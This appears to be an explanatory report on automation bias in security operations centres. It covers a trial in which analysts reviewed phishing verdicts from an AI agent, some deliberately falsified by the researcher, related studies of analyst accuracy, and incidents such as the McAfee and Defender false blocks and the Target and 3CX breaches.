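Each analyst judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono replaced some verdicts with wrong ones. Every queue contained one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious". To justify clearing a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, he reused the agent's reason for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

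The agent therefore appeared to be right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones, and Bono told the second group these rates. Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their combined speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one point for recognising a benign one.

### Where the speed gain came from

With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this from the second group's results on the emails the agent called malicious, as if the analysts had never seen the others. Skipping the emails the agent called benign produced 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations produced the other 17%. Only about 12% of reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without the agent had to read about eight emails to find a malicious one.

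The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It falls to 5.0 if the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If 20% of the emails are also malicious, it falls to 3.1. The formula leaves out the malicious emails that the agent closes, so the gain would look just as large if the agent missed twice as many.

Recall does reflect those misses. With a recall of 80%, the agent passes 80 of every 100 malicious emails to analysts, who recognise 88% of them, or about 70. Analysts without the agent recognised 79 of every 100. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the extra speed did not reduce protection. But one aim of the trial was to check whether recall stayed within about 3 points of the manual level, and the trial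 was too small to rule out a fall of about 15 points.

### How analysts responded to wrong verdicts

The second group judged the whole queue, including the emails that the agent would normally have closed. The table compares their answers with those of the analysts who worked without AI.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Verdict shown | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
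| Not malicious, correct | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

When shown a wrong "not malicious" verdict, 46% of analysts missed the malicious email (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of analysts who saw no verdict (about 9 of 52). Each analyst judged one such email. The 29-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be from about 12 to 46 points.

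The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. In the second group, the wrongly cleared email always came after the five that the agent had called malicious, when analysts may have been tired or expecting only harmless messages. The third group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

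It was reasonable for the analysts to follow the verdict, since they knew that 95% of benign verdicts were right. Across all emails that the agent labeled benign, analysts who saw the verdict were right about 84% of the time, compared with about 66% for those who worked without AI. A benign verdict made analysts less suspicious in general, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

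Analysts confirmed about half of the planted false alarms whether or not they saw the verdict. Bono takes this as evidence that they did not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. He also found that analysts with the agent spent more time on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes per email instead of 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match the total only if they are minutes.) However, the estimated difference in confirmed false alarms is imprecise, and seeing the verdict could have raised the rate by as much as 24 percentage points.

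Analysts working without AI judged these harmless emails malicious about half the time. Across their whole queues, only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were, on average. These errors are a problem for anyone who treats analyst review as the ground truth.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the positive results came from online workers with little stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did work from their own jobs. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-based pay, but a wrong benign verdict still had a large effect on them. The pay also rewarded speed, which may have encouraged them to accept the agent's answer.

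### Is it worth reviewing benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they usually agree with it. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted misses. The table applies the trial's rates to 1,000 emails the agent called harmless, 50 of them wrongly.

| Policy | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst hours |
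|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review with the verdict shown | 27 | 133 | 30 |
| Review without the verdict | 41 | 333 | 40 |

The best policy depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Leaving aside analysts' time, review with the verdict shown is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about five false alarms. When the verdict is hidden, analysts catch another 14 malicious emails but flag another 200 harmless ones, so hiding it is better only if a miss is worse than about 14 false alarms.

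The trial's scoring system gave a malicious email the weight of four harmless ones, and at that ratio Bono is right to leave the emails closed. In the worked example on malware, a miss was 25 times as harmful as a false block, and with that weighting, review without the verdict would be the best of the three policies. A missed phishing email may do less harm than missed ransomware because the employee who reported it was already suspicious, but other employees may have received the same message.

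Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the share of wrong verdicts. If only 5 of the 1,000 emails were malicious, analysts working without the verdict would catch about four of them and flag about 350 harmless ones. A missed malicious email would then have to do more harm than 80 false alarms to justify the work. This assumes that analysts' error rates stay the same when attacks become rarer, which the trial did not test.

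### Alternatives to showing the verdict

In blind review, the analyst judges a case without seeing the machine's verdict. The trial's group without AI worked in much the same way, and that group's 17% miss rate suggests that blind review would catch many more false clearances than review with the verdict shown. But analysts would disagree with the agent on about 374 of the 1,000 emails in the table, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

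The trial did not test random audits of closed cases, but its error rates suggest how to run them. Auditors who see the original verdict may miss nearly half of the wrong closures. Auditors who don't see it would miss fewer, but unless someone checked their answers, the audit would greatly overstate the share of wrong closures. In the example, they would report that 37% of closures were wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

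A third option is to show analysts the evidence an agent has collected but not its conclusion. Bono's trial did not test this, because every analyst who saw the agent's reasons also saw its verdicts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a field study in which Singh and colleagues recommend it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that the study covered 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. These records show what analysts wanted from the models, but not whether seeing evidence without a verdict made the analysts more accurate.

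Evidence can also mislead if the agent leaves out anything that contradicts its conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the task alone. A link to the log entry that proves a login was routine should therefore help more than a fluent written explanation.

Analysts could also commit to a judgement before they see the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, shows that some over-reliance remains. The participants judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong.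 In a SOC, the system could record the first answer and send any later change to a second analyst.

Blind review might also suit analysts' preferences. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025), a survey of 720 analysts, found that they favoured either fully human or fully automated handling and had little interest in a mixture. This finding concerns acceptance and does not show which arrangement produces fewer errors.

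### What a confidence score does to the reviewer

An operator who shows the verdict must also decide what to show with it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four displays with 12 security analysts and 12 students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

| Shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
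|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants did worst when they saw only a confidence score, and 42% said they glanced at the score but rarely looked at the details. They read written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The third display showed, for instance, that an alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. This display improved accuracy but took more effort.

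The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether any of the displays improved on unaided judgement. Each decision took about 20 seconds, far less than a real investigation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that assertive wording made people more likely to accept a recommendation, and that early mistakes by the system led to lasting distrust. They give no sample size or effect sizes in their methods and results. They also say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how they compared people who saw an early mistake with people who did not. The effects are plausible, but the study is weak evidence for them.

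### How accurate are analysts without AI?

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts on alarms from the analysts' own SOC. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six cases and explain each decision, using their usual tools but no AI. They classified 60 of the 72 cases (83%) correctly.

Two of the six cases were real threats. In one, a machine had tried to contact an attacker's server, and three of the 12 analysts called it a false alarm. In the other, security software had quarantined a malicious script. One analyst misjudged it and another gave no answer. Analysts dismissed real threats in 4 of 24 judgements, or 17%. That matches the miss rate of Bono's analysts who worked without AI, but it may be a coincidence because there were so few cases.

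Analysts adequately explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In one case, 11 analysts recognised that activity by software developers was harmless, but only one could say why. One of the weakest performers wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK". The same reasoning can leave an infected machine marked as clean. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's database of machines.

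A correct label without a correct reason may not help anyone recognise the same activity in a slightly different form, which matters for any system that learns from analysts' decisions. Experience did not guarantee good reasoning, since one of the weakest explanations came from someone with over ten years in IT. The study covered one SOC and limited analysts to about five minutes per case, so error rates elsewhere may differ.

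There is less research on malware files themselves. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, 72 novices and 38 experts judged unknown programs from detailed sandbox reports, and both groups relied on roughly the same features. The study compared how people and machines reach a verdict, but it does not show how much a machine's verdict sways people. It therefore leaves open whether Bono's result applies to malware.

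### What analysts mean by a false positive

Even a correct decision can produce an ambiguous label. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, before language models came into wide use. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. The researchers asked what this meant and found that analysts used "false positive" for two different things.

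Some alarms were mistakes. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Most of the others were what one interviewee called benign triggers. The tool had correctly detected something, such as an outdated version of Java, that the organisation knew about and had a business reason to leave alone.

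If analysts label both kinds of alert "benign", a classifier trained on those labels may learn to close every alert about the old Java version, including one raised when an attacker exploits it. Separate labels for "the tool was wrong" and "we accept this risk" would let the operator close the first kind automatically and set an expiry date on the second. The distinction also means the analyst's 99% is not an error rate for the tools.

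Alahmadi and colleagues also found that incentives affected what analysts reported. Some who worked for outside customers passed on doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. A model trained on such escalations would partly reflect those fears.

### Confident and wrong

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals by the training organisation SANS. Significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats were reported by 63% of respondents, up from 45% a year earlier. Common complaints were false alarms, failure to recognise new threats, and output that was confident but wrong. Asked how often an AI security tool had misdirected their team over the past year, 32% said never and 65% gave a number, including 9% who said more than 20 times.

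These counts are not error rates, because the survey had no question about how often the tools were right. More use would produce more reported mistakes even if the tools had improved. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts, and all worked for organisations that used AI or planned to. SANS Institute (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and Arctic Wolf among the survey's sponsors, and Bromiley works for the security company Prophet Security.

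While 45% of teams tracked the time and money that AI saved, only 25% tracked its recall. A team that measures only time saved would consider automatic closure a success even if the AI was missing attacks.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models. One SOC manager described people who see a tool work well and then "skip the review, because it's easier", until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and feeling less responsible when a machine is involved in the decision.

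Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. But analysts in Bono's trial accepted about half of the planted false alarms as real. Extra alarms also add to the workload that makes people skip checks.

### Alert fatigue and a queue of hard cases

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that too many alerts, especially false ones, can cause. Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures of it: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift, in percentage points. A SOC has a problem when any of the three exceeds the level it can tolerate.

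The volume of alerts is well documented, at least in surveys. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false alarms. The evidence that analysts become less accurate under this load is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues cite reports from practitioners and the impressions of analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues. They also say that overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or trusting the tool's severity rating.

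Automatic handling should reduce the number of cases analysts review, but it also changes which cases remain. At Sophos, where the system closed 61% of alerts, the share worth investigating would rise from about 13% of all alerts to about a third of those left. Analysts who find real problems more often may stay more attentive. But the remaining cases also take longer, and analysts get fewer easy decisions between difficult ones. Both effects are inferences, and the studies described here did not measure which is stronger.

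Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth under the time limit. Whether the same happens to analysts with a queue of difficult alerts is unknown.

The effect on skill is also mostly inferred. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees compared it to the loss of map reading and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. Bono found indirect evidence that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than others. This is probably because junior staff spend more time on reported phishing emails. If recent practice matters that much, analysts may get worse at a task once a machine does most of it.

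Routine cases also teach beginners what normal activity looks like. Bromiley says in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* that courses can teach how AI tools fail, but people learn how much to doubt a particular output only through practice. A SOC could keep some routine cases in the queue for practice and plant known attacks among them, as Bono did. Comparing analysts' accuracy on the planted cases early and late in a shift, and before and after automation, would measure changes in vigilance and skill, which are now mostly guessed at.

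## What incidents show about the cost of each error

Records of incidents that companies had to explain to customers, regulators or legislators show real losses, whereas the wrong verdicts in Bono's trial harmed nobody and the worked example on costs used invented prices. In two of the best-documented cases, a faulty update made security software disable or delete harmless files on many machines. In two others, the software detected an attack, but people did not act on the warning.

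### McAfee, April 2010

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to its malware definitions, numbered 5958. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software then identified svchost.exe as a virus. This core Windows file runs many background services, including some for networking. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reproduces the error message, which stated that the file "contains the W32/Wecorl.a Virus". The definition either matched a file or didn't, so there was no middle band that could have sent the case to an analyst.

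The software installed the update, found the supposed virus and tried to clean or quarantine it, all automatically. According to a Microsoft alert posted by Marcho (2010), some computers then restarted repeatedly and at times crashed completely. Others lost their network connection.

McAfee released the faulty update at 9 a.m. New York time, according to a company statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2010). Customers started a thread about the problem on McAfee's support forum at 9:54, presumably also New York time, and it had over 27,000 views by early afternoon. Users whose machines had not yet updated could still avoid the fault, and the University of Houston's *False positive detection of w32/wecorl.a in McAfee 5958 DAT* gave users instructions for switching off automatic updates.

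Repairing the affected machines was harder because they had lost their network connection. Many companies distributed definitions through a central McAfee tool, which DShield says appears to have spread the bad update faster. They could not use the same tool to undo the damage. McAfee released a corrected update and a repair program that restored svchost.exe, but someone had to get both onto each disconnected machine. McAfee's instructions, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, warned people not to restart an affected computer before repairing it.

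### Microsoft Defender, January 2023

Microsoft Defender includes optional rules that block behaviour common in attacks. One stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. On 13 January 2023, an update made this rule match files unrelated to macros. Woodgate (2023) says in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that Defender deleted the matching files, most of them shortcuts. A shortcut only points to a program, so the programs were still installed, but users could no longer open them from the desktop, taskbar or Start menu.

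The deletions affected only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of four faulty updates. The incident began at 8:51 UTC, according to Microsoft's notice, which the email provider AppRiver copied. The same day, administrators on the Microsoft Tech Community (2023) forum shared a way to stop the damage. They switched the rule to "audit", which only records what it would have blocked, or to "warn", which lets the user override the block.

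Microsoft released a corrected update on 14 January, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), but the update did not bring back the deleted shortcuts. A recovery script restored some of them, and users had to recreate many others. Woodgate was still revising the recovery instructions on 23 January, so a fault that lasted about a day caused more than a week of repair work.

### Why one wrong rule costs more than many separate mistakes

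The formula used earlier multiplies the chance of a false block by the harm it causes. That works if errors happen separately, but when thousands of machines use the same rule, one mistake can disable all of them at once.

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious false block on any given day. If the errors are independent, the company loses about one machine a day, and the chance of losing more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. If the errors all come from one shared rule, the average is still one machine a day, but the company loses all 10,000 at once, about once every 27 years.

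The second pattern costs far more because the company cannot repair everything at once. Suppose each false block costs 400, as before, plus 300 for every working day that the machine waits for repair. If the company has 20 technicians and each repair takes half an hour, the costs are approximately as follows:

| Machines blocked at once | Time to repair all of them | Average cost per machine | Total cost |
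|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half an hour | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 450 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 working days | 870 | 870,000 |
| 10,000 | 31 working days | 5,100 | 51 million |

Multiplying 10,000 machines by 400 gives only 4 million, less than a tenth of the total in the last row. Even the larger total leaves out customers who go elsewhere and staff who can't work because a colleague's machine is down.

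A more thorough check before blocking can therefore pay for itself even when an error is very unlikely. If a test on a set of standard Windows machines costs 5,000 and reliably catches this kind of mistake, it is worth running whenever the chance of a failure costing 51 million exceeds 1 in 10,000. This assumes the delay does no harm, which may be false during an outbreak.

McAfee's definition and Microsoft's rule were fixed rules with no confidence score, but classifiers can fail in the same way, because every machine that runs the same model gives an identical file the same score. If the model gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, as MalConv did for programs built with an unfamiliar toolchain, agreement among 10,000 machines adds no evidence.

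### Limiting the damage of a false block

In a staged release, the vendor first sends an update to a small group of machines and waits before sending it to the rest. If the first stage covers 1% of a million machines, a fault can disable at most 10,000 before the vendor stops the release. The McAfee complaints began within about an hour, so even a short wait might have prevented much of the damage.

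The first group has to include some machines on which the fault occurs. McAfee's fault affected only one version of Windows, and Defender's affected only machines where one optional rule was set to block. If 2% of machines have the vulnerable configuration, a random group of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. The vendor also has to watch for machines that stop reporting. A computer that has lost its network connection can't send an error report, so a vendor that counted only error reports could miss a serious fault.

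Waiting also leaves the remaining machines without the new protection. Bad Rabbit infected nine customers within 14 minutes, so an hour's delay can allow many more infections. As a compromise, the software could block a newly arrived file at once but require further checks before removing one that has been on thousands of machines for months. This would have protected svchost.exe without delaying the response to a new ransomware program.

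An allow-list protects critical files more directly by listing those that the software must not remove without approval. The list should identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents that changes if anyone alters the file, because a list of names would protect any malware called svchost.exe. Allow-lists suit Windows system files, which are identical on many machines, but not shortcuts, whose contents vary from one user to another. For shortcuts, the software could pause a rule that suddenly deletes hundreds of files and ask an administrator to check it.

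Quarantine is safer than deletion because it keeps the file. In the McAfee case, administrators could restore svchost.exe from quarantine after installing the correction, as Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains. But quarantine was still hard to reverse because the computer needed that file to work properly. An action is reversible in practice only if staff can undo it on every affected machine, preferably remotely. Isolating a machine meets this condition if its security software can still receive the command to reconnect it.

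### 3CX, March 2023

False blocks of this kind make people doubt later warnings about trusted software, and some of those warnings are right. 3CX, which makes a phone system for businesses, had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to Creative Collaboration's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica article. Attackers inserted malicious code into its desktop program, which 3CX then signed and distributed. A digital signature shows who issued a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer's systems were free of intruders.

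The security company SentinelOne (2023) says its software began detecting suspicious behaviour by the program on 22 March. Automatic handling worked as intended on machines running the software, which blocked the infected installers and quarantined them by default. The malicious code would have downloaded icon files containing hidden data, and the final stage of the attack was a program for stealing information.

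On 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone was seeing the same alerts from other antivirus products. The company's support team knew about the detections but made the mistake of taking no action for a week. Trend Micro's *Information on Attacks Involving 3CX Desktop App* (2023) reports that 3CX later advised customers to uninstall the desktop program and use its web version.

During that week, 3CX could have withdrawn the program or asked specialists to examine it, and customers could have left it in quarantine. Anyone who made an exception for it would have turned a correct block into a missed attack. The 12 million daily users are an upper limit on how many people were exposed, because quarantine protected some machines and not everyone had an infected version.

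To a customer, the 3CX alerts must have looked much like McAfee's false alarm, since both suddenly flagged a familiar program on many machines. It helps to ask what changed just before the alerts began. In the McAfee case, the detection rules had changed and svchost.exe had not. The 3CX customer reported alerts for a "desktop update", so the program itself had changed. New versions of harmless programs can set off false alarms too, but the change was a good reason to keep the file in quarantine until someone had examined it.

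The customer's question about other antivirus products was sensible, but a lack of alerts from them would have been weak evidence that the program was safe, since most scanners can miss new malware. An allow-list that included every program signed by 3CX would have let the malware through, which is another reason to list exact files instead of publishers.

### Target, November 2013

In the attack on the American retailer Target, the warnings reached a security team that did not act on them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructed the events from testimony, press reports and analyses by security companies:

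- **12 November:** The attackers entered Target's network, using log-in details stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
- **28 November:** At around this date, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server.
- **30 November:** Most of Target's payment terminals were now infected. The attackers installed a second program, designed to send the stolen data out of the network, and Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts.
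- **2 December:** The attackers installed a new version, which set off more alerts. Data began to leave the network.
- **12 December:** The US Department of Justice told Target about the breach.
- **15 December:** Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware.

The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target's chief technology officer resigned.

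FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two security experts say that most FireEye customers did the same. The function had a reputation for flagging harmless data, which could interrupt a company's email and web traffic. To avoid these false blocks, companies left the whole decision to analyst review.

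Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told senators that the security team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity. The Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says* quotes him as saying the company was asking "hard questions regarding the judgments that were made at that time". So this was a failure of human judgement after a correct detection, not an automatic clearance. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee suggests that staff might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many of them.

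Automatic deletion might not have stopped the attackers for good. They already controlled the payment terminals and could have tried another way to send out the data. But the first FireEye alerts came two days before data began to leave, so even a temporary block would have given the security team more time to find the attackers.

### More recent cases

The 2023 attack on Capita, a British outsourcing company, shows that responding slowly to an alert can be expensive. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the attack in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). On 22 March 2023, an employee accidentally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automatic action, but Capita did not quarantine the device for another 58 hours. By then, the attackers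 had spread through its systems. Capita admitted liability and agreed to pay a £14 million fine.

Capita aimed to respond to such an alert within one hour. The ICO found that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the data theft and the ransomware that followed, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*. The security team often had only one analyst per shift and had missed its response targets for some time.

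*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how two organisations responded to simulated attacks they had requested. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results in August 2026. At a water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At a government organisation, the security team received low- and medium-severity alerts about the attack but did not respond. Thousands of false positives, some with higher severity ratings, had buried the real alerts.

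In *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, Paganini (2026) reports that the government organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it. Cyber Security News reports that the organisation's analysts dismissed a real alert about a server used to manage other computers because they couldn't find out who was responsible for it. They also had little authority to act and no standard procedure for passing on reports of suspicious activity.

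Fast isolation did not make the water organisation secure. CISA's team continued the exercise from a machine that insiders had provided and gained control of the internal network before the defenders detected and isolated it again.

### What should happen when nobody answers an alert

At Target and Capita, an unanswered alert had nearly the same effect as a clearance, because the attackers could keep working. Analyst review therefore needs a deadline and a default action if no one responds in time. For instance, Capita's system could have isolated the employee's device after an hour without a response, and an analyst could have reconnected it later.

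Whether such a default makes sense depends on how often the alerts are real. In the worked example, a false block costs 400 and a miss costs 10,000, so isolating an unreviewed machine is cheaper on average if more than one such alert in 26 is real. For the domain controller in the earlier example, where a false block costs 50,000 and a miss costs 500,000, more than one in 11 would have to be real. A company with thousands of false alarms a day might fall well short of either figure, and would then need better alerts before it could isolate machines automatically.

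The default also has to allow for many verdicts being wrong for the same reason. If hundreds of machines pass the deadline together because of one new detection rule, isolating them all would repeat McAfee's mistake. The system could isolate the first few and call a senior analyst about the rest.

More analysts might have helped Capita, but the government organisation in the CISA case also needed analysts who could identify a machine's owner and had permission to isolate it. In the 3CX case, a tool correctly flagged a trusted program. Analysts need a better reason than a program's reputation to overrule such a warning.

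### Errors that stay hidden

Case reports do not show how often these errors happen. Four famous incidents could come from a system that fails once in a thousand decisions or once in a billion. News outlets cover a false block if it affects many people, as in TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*, but rarely if it blocks one program at one company. They also seldom cover days when automatic blocking works.

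Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look easier than it was. At the retailer Neiman Marcus, intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system*. The staff did not know which of their alerts would matter, and reviewing those alarms at ten minutes each would have taken almost 10,000 hours.

Missed attacks are even harder to count than false blocks. McAfee's customers noticed their broken computers within about an hour, while Target learned of its breach from the Department of Justice. In Nevada, a state employee downloaded malicious software in May 2025, but the state discovered the attack only in August, when it became a ransomware incident. Recovery cost at least $1.5 million, according to NDTV's *Cyberattack In Nevada Started In May But Only Discovered In August*. An attacker who copies data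 without encrypting anything or selling it may never be detected.

Nobody knows what share of false clearances companies discover. Ten known cases would mean 20 in total if companies discover half, but 1,000 if they discover one in a hundred. Simulated attacks avoid this problem, since CISA could tell the government organisation exactly what its analysts had missed, but these tests cover only organisations that agree to them.
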